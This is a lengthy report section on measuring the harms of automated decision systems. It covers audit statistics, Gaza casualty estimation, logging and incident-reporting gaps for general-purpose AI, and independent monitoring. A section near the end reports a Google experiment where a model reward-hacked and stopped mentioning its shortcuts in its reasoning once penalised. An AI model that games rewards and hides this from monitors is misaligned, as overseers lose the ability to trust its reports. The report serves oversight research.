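An investigator who can get the files should draw a random sample of past decisions and have someone work out the right answer in each case. Suppose the sample contains 300 decisions and all of them were right. If 1% of the institution's decisions were wrong, each one drawn would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of drawing 300 right ones in a row would be

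0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

The investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Decisions audited | Errors found | Error rates consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | Up to 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | Up to 3% |
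| 300 | 0 | Up to 1% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 300 | 15 | 2.8% to 8.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Up to 0.1% |

The same sample size works for an agency that makes 50,000 decisions and for one that makes a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000, so the larger agency could pass this audit and still have wronged thousands of people. The audit also gives little information about small groups. If only 15 of the 300 files concern disabled applicants, and all 15 decisions were right, the error rate for disabled applicants could still be as high as 18%.

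Missing files can add more uncertainty than sampling does. If staff can't find 30 of the 300 files and the other 270 decisions were right, the error rate in the sample is between 0% and 10%. The investigator should report that range and not replace the missing files with others, because the missing files may be the ones where something went wrong.

Reviewers also overlook errors. To estimate how many, the investigator can slip 20 cases with known mistakes into the pile. If the reviewers catch only ten, they probably miss about half of the other errors too. In that case, if they found no errors in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the error rate is closer to 2% than 1%. To test whether the list of decisions is complete, the investigator can check that it includes cases a court has already overturned.

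Institutions often audit complaints because someone has already pulled those files. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong. One in ten of the people it wronged complains, as does one in a hundred of the others. The agency receives 145 complaints and finds 50 of them, or 34%, justified. That share is nearly seven times the true error rate of 5%, yet the audit has found only a tenth of the wrong decisions.

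Trends in the share of complaints that are justified can also mislead. If the agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions the next year but only 4% of the people it wronged complain, that share falls slightly, to 31%.

A random audit avoids this problem, but it is limited to what reviewers can determine from the files. For instance, a lender can learn whether refused borrowers would have repaid only by randomly approving some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

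### Testing the service from outside

If an institution won't share its records, outsiders can still test its service by using it. They can call a helpline with a question whose answer they already know, or submit an application that has only one correct outcome under the rules. Because they run every test themselves, they know the total number and can calculate an error rate. Senate staff measured waiting times at Social Security this way, and testers could also measure wrong answers.

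A small number of tests can show that errors are common but not how common. If testers get a wrong answer on 6 of 20 calls, the true error rate could be from 12% to 54%. That is enough to refute an agency's claim of 99% accuracy. Twenty right answers wouldn't confirm the claim, however, because the error rate could still be as high as 14%. Comparing employees with software takes far more calls. Testers would have to make nearly 700 to each to reliably tell a 10% error rate among employees from a 15% rate for software.

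Testers can learn more from a small sample by sending applications in pairs that differ in a single detail, such as the applicant's name. Suppose that in 40 of 50 pairs both applications get the same result, and that in nine of the other ten the applicant with a foreign name does worse. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

If software always gives the same output for the same input, one pair of applications that differ only in the name and get different results proves that the name changed the result in that case. A language model may answer differently each time, so testers have to repeat each application. Either way, testers don't learn how many real people the system has harmed, because that depends on who applies.

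An institution may recognise the testers and treat them better, or their invented cases may be simpler than real ones. As a check, volunteers with genuine claims can share their results. If they do much worse than the testers, the tests are not representative. Submitting a false benefit claim can also be a crime, and nobody can submit test cases to an army that is choosing targets.

### Comparing an Israeli database with Gaza's death toll

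In war, outsiders sometimes have totals that two bodies gathered separately. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, combines figures from opposing sides.

One figure came from a classified database in which Israeli military intelligence lists 47,653 people it considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, had by then counted about 53,000 dead without separating fighters from civilians. If the 8,900 were the only militants among the dead, the civilian share was

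(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 = 83%

Leaving out the probable deaths raises it to 86%.

The true share could be lower, because the database omits fighters whom the army killed but couldn't name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. An opinion piece, The Forward's *There’s a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza*, argues on these grounds that the number of militants killed may be closer to the 17,000 to 20,000 that Israel has claimed. The share could also be higher, because the ministry has missed many deaths. A later survey suggests that it missed about 35%, which would turn 53,000 into roughly 81,000. The table gives the civilian share under each combination:

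| Militants killed | If 53,000 people died | If 81,000 people died |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (certain) | 86% | 91% |
| 8,900 (certain and probable) | 83% | 89% |
| 20,000 (the army chief's figure in January 2025) | 62% | 75% |

Readers have good reason to distrust the figure of 20,000. Intelligence sources told the reporters that high totals such as 17,000 had come from an older database without names, and an official security source said those totals rested largely on officers' testimony. One battalion in Rafah listed as terrorists about 100 people it had killed, although one of its officers said that all but two had been unarmed. But the count of 8,900 may still be incomplete, because nobody knows how many unnamed fighters died. The "at least" in the headline is therefore too strong.

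The army confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply, in late July, did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, when The Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures "incorrect". It did not give other figures or explain why it had changed its reply.

Israel has also long disputed the ministry's total. In January 2026, Arab News reported that an Israeli official had accepted a toll of about 70,000, with the proportion of civilians still under review (*Israeli military accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s toll of conflict deaths*, 2026). A military spokesperson then denied that the army had accepted the ministry's figures (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*, 2026). *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies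 that found no sign of systematic over-reporting by the ministry.

The reporters obtained the numbers in the database but not the names, so they couldn't check whether the ministry had recorded the same 8,900 deaths. With the names, they could also have estimated the share of deaths the ministry had missed. If the ministry's list included, for example, 60% of the militants the army knew to be dead, the ministry had presumably missed about 40% of militants' deaths, and perhaps a similar share of everyone else's.

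### Capture–recapture with two lists

Capture–recapture uses that comparison to estimate the total. Suppose a hospital has a list of 600 people killed in a city, volunteers have collected 500 names from obituaries, and 200 names are on both lists.

The hospital therefore recorded 200 of the 500 people in the obituaries, or 40%. If those 500 are typical of everyone who died, the hospital recorded 40% of all deaths. Its 600 names are then 40% of the total, which must be 1,500:

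total deaths = 600 × 500 ÷ 200 = 1,500

The two lists together contain 600 + 500 − 200 = 900 different people, so 600 of the dead are on neither list.

The step from 500 obituaries to all deaths requires the lists to be independent, meaning that a person on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. The lists must also match correctly. In each of these invented cases, 1,500 people really died:

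| What happened | Hospital list | Obituary list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 600 | 500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Volunteers copied another 100 names from the hospital | 600 | 600 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Volunteers looked mainly for deaths the hospital had missed | 600 | 500 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Both lists cover the centre well and the suburbs badly | 600 | 500 | 340 | 882 |
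| Different spellings hid 40 of the matches | 600 | 500 | 160 | 1,875 |

In the fourth case, nobody copied anything. Each list has 80% of the 500 deaths in the centre, but the hospital recorded only 20% of the 1,000 deaths in the suburbs and the volunteers found 10%. People from the centre tend to be on both lists and people from the suburbs on neither, so the overlap makes the lists look far more complete than they are. Estimating the two areas separately gives the correct totals of 500 and 1,000. Analysts can do this only for differences they know about and have recorded. *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings*, which used the method, reports that its sources under-reported children's deaths, so some of these deaths could be missing from every list.

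Matching names is often difficult too. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of nine communities in Yemen, reports that many people there share names and that informants had trouble recalling full names after a long time. A missed match counts one death as two and raises the estimate, while a false match lowers it.

A third list helps analysts detect dependence between the other two, because they can check whether those two overlap more than chance would produce among the people on the third. They then fit several models, each allowing different pairs of lists to depend on each other. Models that fit the data reasonably well can still disagree about how many people every list missed, because there is no data on those people. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* applied this approach to three lists of people killed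 between December 2018 and February 2019, which contained 69 deaths in all. One model estimated 1 unlisted death and another estimated 16, with an interval from 3 to 127. The weighted average was 6.

### The capture–recapture estimate for Gaza

Gaza suits the method unusually well because so many of the dead have been named. In a sample of incidents from October 2023, Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* found that 90% of the victims had been publicly identified, compared with 4% in the Battle of Mosul in Iraq.

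*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, The Lancet, 2025) used three lists of people who died of injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. One came from the Health Ministry's hospital records, one from an online survey in which the ministry asked the public to report deaths, and one from obituaries on social media. The researchers filled in missing details statistically, fitted models with different dependencies between the lists, and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval from 55,298 to 78,525.

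The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths for the period, according to *Gaza*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), where the lead researcher works. That count missed 41% of the estimated total. People easily misread this percentage. The Forward, for example, wrote that the toll might be up to 40% higher than the ministry's count, but the estimate is 70% higher.

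The most serious criticism, from Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, is that two of the three lists came from the ministry. Dependence between those two lists could bias the estimate in either direction. Families who knew that a hospital had registered a death may not have bothered with the online survey, which would make the estimate too high. Families in contact with the authorities may have been more likely to have a death recorded on both lists, which would make it too low. Spagat and colleagues also point out that the intervals from plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the bottom of this wider range is about 25% above the ministry's count, so the evidence that deaths went unrecorded is much stronger than that for any particular total.

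In JNS's *‘Evidence of bias’ in journal piece on Gaza war deaths, scholars say*, Joel Zivot of Emory University called the study "classic data torturing" and said it was full of anti-Israel opinion. The researchers' opinions don't affect how many names the lists share, but they could influence the choice of models, so the full range of estimates matters more than the average.

### Household surveys

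A survey can estimate deaths without an existing list of them. Interviewers visit a random sample of households and ask who has died, and researchers scale the result up to the whole population. Spagat and colleagues did this in Gaza between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025.

Interviewers spoke to one person in each of 2,000 households. That person first listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, the day before the war, and then said what had happened to each of them. This order makes it harder to add a dead cousin from another household, whose own family might also report the death. Of the 9,729 people the interviews covered who had lived in the households before the war, 393 had died violently.

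The sample had too many men and small households, so the researchers weighted the answers to match Gaza's pre-war population. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% interval from 63,600 to 86,800. Without the weighting, the estimate would have been 85,200. The ministry had counted 49,090, or 35% fewer than the weighted estimate.

Several gaps probably make the survey's estimate too low. Nobody could report the deaths in a household with no survivors. Interviewers couldn't enter Gaza City, Rafah or the north, so they relied on people who had fled those areas. The researchers also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

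In June 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin published a critical letter in the same journal. They objected, among other things, that a single team of interviewers had recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues had already examined this team. They explained that it had worked in heavily bombed areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. When they excluded the team, their estimate fell to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100), still above the ministry's count.

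Removing one team doesn't answer the letter's other objections. The critics used location data to argue that interviewers covered only small parts of their areas and mostly visited homes along main roads, according to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (2026). Those homes may have suffered either more or less than others. *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* (Steigman, 2026) reports that some sampling areas overlapped, which means the survey may have counted some deaths twice. Sampled households were smaller than the Gaza average, which is some evidence that people did not add relatives from elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out other double counting. These objections make the survey's total less certain than its interval suggests, and Spagat and colleagues themselves caution that the interval reflects only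 sampling error.

The survey and the capture–recapture study cover different periods, but their estimates of the share of deaths the ministry missed can be compared. Using their 95% intervals, that share is 32% to 52% for the capture–recapture study and 23% to 43% for the survey. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement on a substantial undercount is better evidence than either result alone.

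This doesn't justify applying the same correction indefinitely. *War, So Much War… Death, How Much Death* (Acosta, Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 115,000 people died directly from the war up to October 2025, with a range from 104,000 to 129,000. The estimate starts from the ministry's count of 67,160 and assumes that the count still missed 40% of deaths. If it missed only 30% by then, the total would be about 96,000. The gap may well have changed, because families and officials can register old deaths late. The reported toll has since reached 74,618 (WAFA, *Gaza death toll rises to 74,618 since October 2023, with 175,925 injured*, 2026), and part of that increase may be deaths that occurred much earlier.

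### Death registers and excess deaths

Some harms are hard to recognize in any single case. If a man dies of heart failure three months after an agency stops his benefit, his family may not connect the two events. An investigator can instead compare the number of deaths with the number expected. Spagat and colleagues did this for deaths from illness and accidents in Gaza. They estimated 16,300 such deaths, about 8,540 more than peacetime projections for the same period.

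In a country with a reliable death register, an investigator who has ID numbers for the people whose benefits the agency stopped can count the deaths without a survey. Suppose 100,000 people lost a benefit and 620 of them died within a year, while death rates among similar people who kept theirs would imply 500 deaths. The excess is 120, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 170.

Matching by ID number avoids most of the trouble with names. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* used Palestinian ID numbers to link the ministry's death lists to health records from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The researchers searched by name, allowing for different spellings, only when UNRWA had recorded a death and the person's ID number wasn't on the ministry's lists.

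The comparison group is the weak point. If the agency is more likely to stop the benefits of people who are too ill to answer letters, more of them would have died even if their benefits had continued. The investigator can check this by comparing the two groups' death rates or hospital visits before the decision. A register also covers only deaths, so it can't show how many people lost their homes.

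### Why a total cannot identify the software's part

Even an exact death toll for Gaza would not show how many people died in strikes on targets that software helped choose. Finding that number requires a link from each death to a strike and a record of whether software helped choose that strike's target.

Outsiders can sometimes link civilian deaths to a particular strike. Airwars' investigators spent nine months comparing reports of civilian deaths at known locations with more than 600 video clips of air strikes that the Israeli military had published. They matched at least 17 incidents, in which at least 448 civilians died. They would need the army's own records to find out whether software had selected any of those 17 targets. The US military accepted that it had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi but could not establish whether AI had been involved.

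Totals are similarly limited as legal evidence. In *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the philosopher Oded Hen argues that a ratio for a whole war can't establish whether a particular attack was lawful, because legality depends on what the attackers could reasonably have known at the time. Hen accepts that such ratios can justify a closer investigation.

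A benefits agency's auditor faces the same problem after finding that 5% of decisions were wrong, if the files don't show which decisions involved software. The auditor may still know which offices used the software and when they started. If so, the auditor can estimate the software's average effect by comparing error rates in those offices and others, before and after it was introduced. This estimate can't show whether the software affected the decision to stop a particular claimant's benefit.

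## What is recorded about general-purpose AI after release

A benefits agency's auditor usually knows which software the agency bought and which offices use it. Outsiders may not know this about general-purpose AI, because one model can work inside thousands of products that carry other companies' names. Stein and Dunlop observe in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that most governments don't know whether their country's courts and utility companies use general-purpose AI.

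### Who sees the prompts and who sees the harm

Several companies may stand between the developer and the person affected. Stein and colleagues describe how the French developer Mistral offered one of its models through Microsoft, which ran it on its servers for other companies' applications. As the host, Microsoft received the prompts and replies. OpenAI both develops the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it receives everything users type. If someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer, no company receives the prompts or replies.

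None of these companies automatically learns what happened to people afterwards. Suppose a health insurer receives 100,000 claims a month from 200 hospitals. It uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, to check whether each claim has medical records attached. The agent cancels any claim that still lacks them after ten days. But it can't read one type of scanned file, so it treats those records as missing. Of the 4,000 claims it cancels each month, 1,000 had the records attached.

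| | What they can see | Why they miss the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The agent's prompts and replies | The prompt says that no records arrived, and the agent applies the insurer's rule correctly |
| Insurer | 4,000 cancellations a month, up from 3,000 when clerks did the work, and a few dozen complaints | Every file gives "records not received" as the reason, and staff settle each complaint separately |
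| Hospitals | About five wrongly unpaid claims each per month | Claims go unpaid for many reasons, and no hospital knows that software cancelled these |

The insurer might assume that its clerks had been too lenient, which would explain the extra 1,000 cancellations. Its files would support that view because they contain the agent's conclusion and no independent evidence. Some patients receive the hospital's bill and put off further treatment, and none of the three would record that delay as an effect of the software.

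Combining the three sets of records reveals the error. The hospitals have receipts showing when they sent the medical records for each claim. Matching those receipts to the 4,000 cancellations identifies the 1,000 wrong ones, and the agent's log shows that all 1,000 involved the same type of file. The insurer's total then shows that these errors made up a quarter of cancellations and 1% of all claims. This works only if all three sets identify each claim by the same number.

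The insurer could discover the problem more cheaply by asking hospitals about 100 randomly chosen cancelled claims. It would probably find that between 17 and 35 had their records attached. But the insurer would have to choose to look for this mistake, which saves it money.

If ten insurers use the same model and all have this problem, each sees only its own cancellations. The developer or host has an advantage because it may be able to see the same failure at all ten. Stein and colleagues raise a similar concern about recruitment. If many employers screen applications with the same few systems, any discrimination by those systems could affect the same applicants at one employer after another.

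### The gaps that NIST found

Practitioners describe a similar division of knowledge. Rao and colleagues' NIST document draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It reports that developers often don't know how customers use a model unless the customers monitor its use and tell them. Companies that buy AI products, in turn, can't see what the supplier does with their data. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, which their employers can't see.

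Even a company that wants complete logs may struggle to assemble them, because the parts of an AI system often run on different servers and each keeps its own log. Asking users doesn't reliably supply the missing data. One participant warned that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer.

Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A newspaper might report that an AI agent had deleted a company's files, but it probably wouldn't report five unpaid claims at one hospital.

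The NIST document is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often each gap hides a harm, and the participants' comments are anonymous. It focuses on the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, so a patient's unpaid hospital bill is at the edge of its scope. An insurer could monitor everything within that scope, such as response times, security and changes in the model's performance, and still not learn that it had wrongly cancelled 1,000 claims.

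### Joining data on integration, use and incidents

To let governments combine what different companies know, Stein and colleagues suggest the following requests:

- Hosts could report how much each industry and region uses a model. This is integration data, which shows where companies have built the model into their products.
- Application providers could report what people use the product for and which tools it can operate, such as a web browser.
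- Companies could report misuse, for instance how many accounts they closed, while governments gather evidence of harm from incident reports and surveys of the people affected.

An insurance regulator could use integration data to decide which claims to check, without reading any prompts. Suppose it knows which insurers adopted the agent and when, and the share of claims cancelled rises from 3% to 4% at the ten adopters but stays at 3% at ten other insurers. The adopters may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't identify which claims were wrongly cancelled, but the regulator now knows where to draw a random sample.

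Precedents show that governments can collect this kind of information from private companies. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-wide data on drugs with observations from individual doctors. These precedents are weaker evidence that the information would reveal harm from AI, because one model may be used for hundreds of unrelated tasks, while a drug has a fairly short list of approved uses.

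Stein and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Companies may regard figures on their customers as commercially sensitive. If they have to report the misuse they detect, they may look for it less. Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, but people who know that others will read their chats may write different things, and those who agree may not be typical users. Usage data is even harder to collect for downloadable models, because thousands of small companies and individuals may host them.

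### What developers publish

More developers monitor their products than publish what they find. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviewed the practices of 12 providers of general-purpose models as of November 2024. Between four and six monitored for incidents or violations of their policies, and at most a few published summaries of what they found. None systematically reported incidents to an outside body or had created tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders.

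Laws have since required some of these reports, so the review is better evidence of what companies did voluntarily than of what they do now. It also relied on what companies had disclosed, so it could have missed incident reports that developers made privately.

Pratt and Tanjaya single out Anthropic's usage reports as an early example for others to build on. The company's Clio software analyses conversations in bulk and summarises what people use the Claude models for, while protecting individual users' privacy. Clio's creators have warned that it can't establish what users intended, and that chat data don't directly show AI's effects on society. In the insurance example, such a summary might show that many businesses use Claude to process claims, but it wouldn't show that a quarter of the cancellations were wrong.

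Safety reports published at release mainly describe tests the developer ran beforehand. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts in no more than one page. Google may well do more monitoring than it describes. But to learn how often the model has harmed someone, readers would need a different kind of report, published some months after release.

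### What deletion and privacy rules remove

A hospital may take three months to notice that an insurer hasn't paid, query the bill and learn that the claim was cancelled. If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days, its part of the use record will be gone by then. The insurer may have kept its own copy, but if it relied on the developer's log, it will have only the result.

There are good reasons to delete prompts. The ones in this example contain medical records, and people also tell chatbots about their debts, marriages and politics. Once a log is deleted, hackers can't steal it. Stein and Dunlop warn that governments could limit political freedom by scanning people's conversations with AI, especially in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. Pratt and Tanjaya write that companies may have no legal right to share logs containing personal data without consent, and that promises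 to business customers can prevent developers from disclosing how those customers use a model.

Removing names doesn't always hide people's identities. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's actions could identify its user, even if an ID number reveals nothing. Researchers can reduce this risk by adding a little random noise to published totals. If the noise is about ten in either direction, a regulator could still detect 1,000 wrong cancellations at an insurer but couldn't rely on a count of five at one hospital.

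These arguments are strongest against letting developers or governments keep whole conversations, and much weaker against a short use record that the insurer could store with the claim file it already has to keep. The record would contain the claim number, the time, the model's version, a list of the files received and the action taken. The insurer could keep it for as long as a patient can dispute the decision, while the developer deletes the prompts on schedule. A record of a private chatbot conversation, however, would often be a new intrusion, because no institution already has a file on the person.

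### Incidents that developers must report

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

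1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

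A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have provided expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

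The insurer's agent falls far short of this. If the average claim is worth $5,000, the agent wrongly withholds $5 million a month and would need almost 17 years to reach $1 billion. Even then, the losses would come from many separate decisions, and a mistaken cancellation is neither a cyberattack nor theft. Medical advice that killed 60 people one at a time would probably fall outside the definition too.

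From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay.

| Law | Deadline | What triggers a report | Ordinary harms below the threshold |
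|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Death or injury after a breach of the weights or loss of control, a catastrophe, or dangerous deception | Wrongly cancelled claims, biased hiring, and probably a single death after bad advice |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A critical safety incident | Apparently much the same |
| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | Small financial losses, minor injuries, and weeks spent correcting a mistake |

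The EU threshold is much lower than California's, since one death can be enough. A patient's serious illness might also count if it followed the insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. But the developer would have to know about the illness and connect it to its model, and in the example it sees only prompts and replies. California's 15-day period likewise starts only when the developer discovers the incident. These laws therefore work best for events that developers can see for themselves, such as a theft of model weights.

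The AI Act imposes separate reporting duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, whatever model the systems run on. These duties could apply to software that decides on public benefits. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that sets prices for life and health insurance, but apparently not software that handles claims. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

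California's high threshold is defensible because the legislature wrote the law to address catastrophic risks, and an emergency office that received every chatbot complaint could overlook a serious warning. Insurance regulators are better placed to handle cancelled claims. They could ask on their complaint forms whether software made the decision, though many patients wouldn't know.

The public will learn little from the individual Californian reports because the law exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and will start producing a report on the incidents in 2027. Members of the public can also submit incidents. The reporting form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use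 of the model. It doesn't have to include the number of people who use the model, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

### When a system stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. An experiment at Google shows how this text can become a less reliable record of what a system did and why.

During training, a model earns a score for completing tasks. It may learn shortcuts that earn the score without doing the work, such as making a program pass its tests when the program doesn't function. Developers call this reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's findings from a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum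 LessWrong, quotes the main results from the full report:

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the model's mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that it was behaving much better. If the signs in its solutions are a fair measure of shortcuts, the model took 1,260 by the end for every 1,000 it took at the start. Of these, the number it didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459.

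In a comparable run without this penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the reduction, rather than training in general. The size of the effect and how often it occurs elsewhere are less certain, because Google analysed a single small run that was not part of any model it released.

Penalising a system for admitting misconduct can reduce the admissions without reducing the misconduct. The insurer could do this by accident if it lowered the agent's score for writing "I could not open the attachment", because a clerk then has to spend time on the claim. If the insurer trains the agent on those scores, the agent may learn to write "no attachment" instead. The insurer would then count fewer unreadable files, while the number of wrongly cancelled claims stayed the same or rose.

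The written reasoning is still worth keeping. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, and an investigator could have used those mentions as leads. But a fall in mentions isn't evidence that misconduct has fallen. Google's researchers could tell whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts or only mentioning fewer because they also examined its solutions. The insurer would need ordinary software, rather than the agent, to log the files that arrived, the files the agent opened and the commands it sent. It would also need to check a sample of the agent's decisions against the hospitals' receipts.

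### How far the earlier cases apply

General-purpose AI shares some features with the systems used by armies, police forces and welfare agencies, including high volume. The insurer can't have a person re-examine 100,000 claims a month, just as US Central Command didn't have enough staff to assess every report of civilian harm in Iran. Rao and colleagues report similar worries about whether human reviewers can keep up as companies expand their use of AI.

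When an AI agent replaces a worker, people also lose contact with someone who might notice a problem. A Social Security employee might notice that a caller has misunderstood an answer. A clerk who couldn't open a file might have phoned the hospital, but the agent applies the rule without following up.

Links between outcomes and the AI systems involved are also missing, as they were after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A hospital knows that an insurer didn't pay, but not that an AI agent cancelled the claim or which company's model the agent used. These links may be harder to establish than in the military case, because the records belong to separate companies whose contracts may forbid them to share data.

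Keeping a use record is easier for an AI agent than for an army. An army has to send someone or collect intelligence to find out who died in a house, whereas an AI agent's actions already pass through computers that can record them. If each short record takes up a kilobyte, the insurer's 100,000 claims need 100 megabytes a month, about as much as a few dozen photographs. When a use record is missing, the most likely reasons are a contract, a privacy rule or a decision not to keep it. Use records were also missing for police reports drafted with Axon's software, and Axon was able to fix this after California required police to keep first drafts.

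Reading the logs costs more than storing them. Rao and colleagues report that participants considered thorough monitoring expensive, particularly for agents that work on long tasks. A company can have another model read the logs, but that model will also make mistakes, so people still have to check a sample. Even a complete log won't show whether a patient went without treatment.

The before-and-after comparison also gives different results for different uses of the same model. The insurer's clerks used to make notes on each claim, so an auditor can check whether the agent's log contains the same information. But someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have asked a relative, which would have left no record. In that case AI has created a new record, even if the developer soon deletes it.

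Logs are especially useful once someone has discovered an error, because the software may have made the same mistake thousands of times. Michigan's unemployment agency took two years to re-examine its fraud findings, but the insurer could search its log for the unreadable file type and find every wrongly cancelled claim within minutes, including those that no patient or hospital had disputed. If the agent had been running for a year and the log went back only 30 days, the search would find about 1,000 of the 12,000 wrongly cancelled claims.

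## Keeping monitoring independent of the deploying institution

The insurer could search its log and find the wrongly cancelled claims within minutes, but it could also choose not to search, delete the log after a week, or keep the results to itself. An independent monitor is a body that can obtain, keep and publish outcome data without the deploying institution's consent. Most existing monitors can do only some of these things.

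### Five questions to ask about a monitor

1. Who notices the harm? If only the institution's own staff can notice it, the monitor hears of it when they choose to mention it.
2. Who holds the raw records? A monitor that receives only totals can't check how the institution calculated them.
3. Who appoints and pays the monitor? Anyone who can dismiss the monitor or cut its budget can weaken it without touching a single investigation.
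4. Who can compel access? Without this power, the monitor sees what the institution agrees to show.
5. Who may publish? A finding that stays private corrects one case at most.

Monitoring can fail because of one weakness even if it is otherwise sound. The Australian tribunal that heard Robodebt cases was separate from the department, saw the evidence and rejected hundreds of debts, but the public didn't see its rulings.

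| Arrangement | Who notices | Who holds the raw records | Who appoints and pays | Who can compel access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Complainants, Congress, auditors | The agency | The president appoints most at large agencies, Congress pays | The inspector general, by law | The inspector general, after the agency has seen a draft |
| NASA's aviation reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew | NASA | NASA runs the system, the aviation regulator pays | Nobody | NASA, without names |
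| US air accident investigators | Almost everyone, after a crash | Airlines and manufacturers, until investigators collect them | The president appoints, Congress pays | The investigators | The investigators |
| Airwars | Relatives, local media | Airwars has the reports of deaths, the military has the strike log | Airwars and its donors | Nobody | Airwars |
| A public reporting channel | People who used the system | Whoever runs the channel | Whoever runs the channel | Nobody | Whoever runs the channel |
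| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI invites them | Nobody | The evaluators, after OpenAI's redactions |

### The waiting time that disappeared from an audit

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit, but they can choose their own subjects and have a legal right to the agency's records. More than 170 state and local offices follow the same model, according to Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), who argue that these offices succeed only if they can act as "independent truth tellers".

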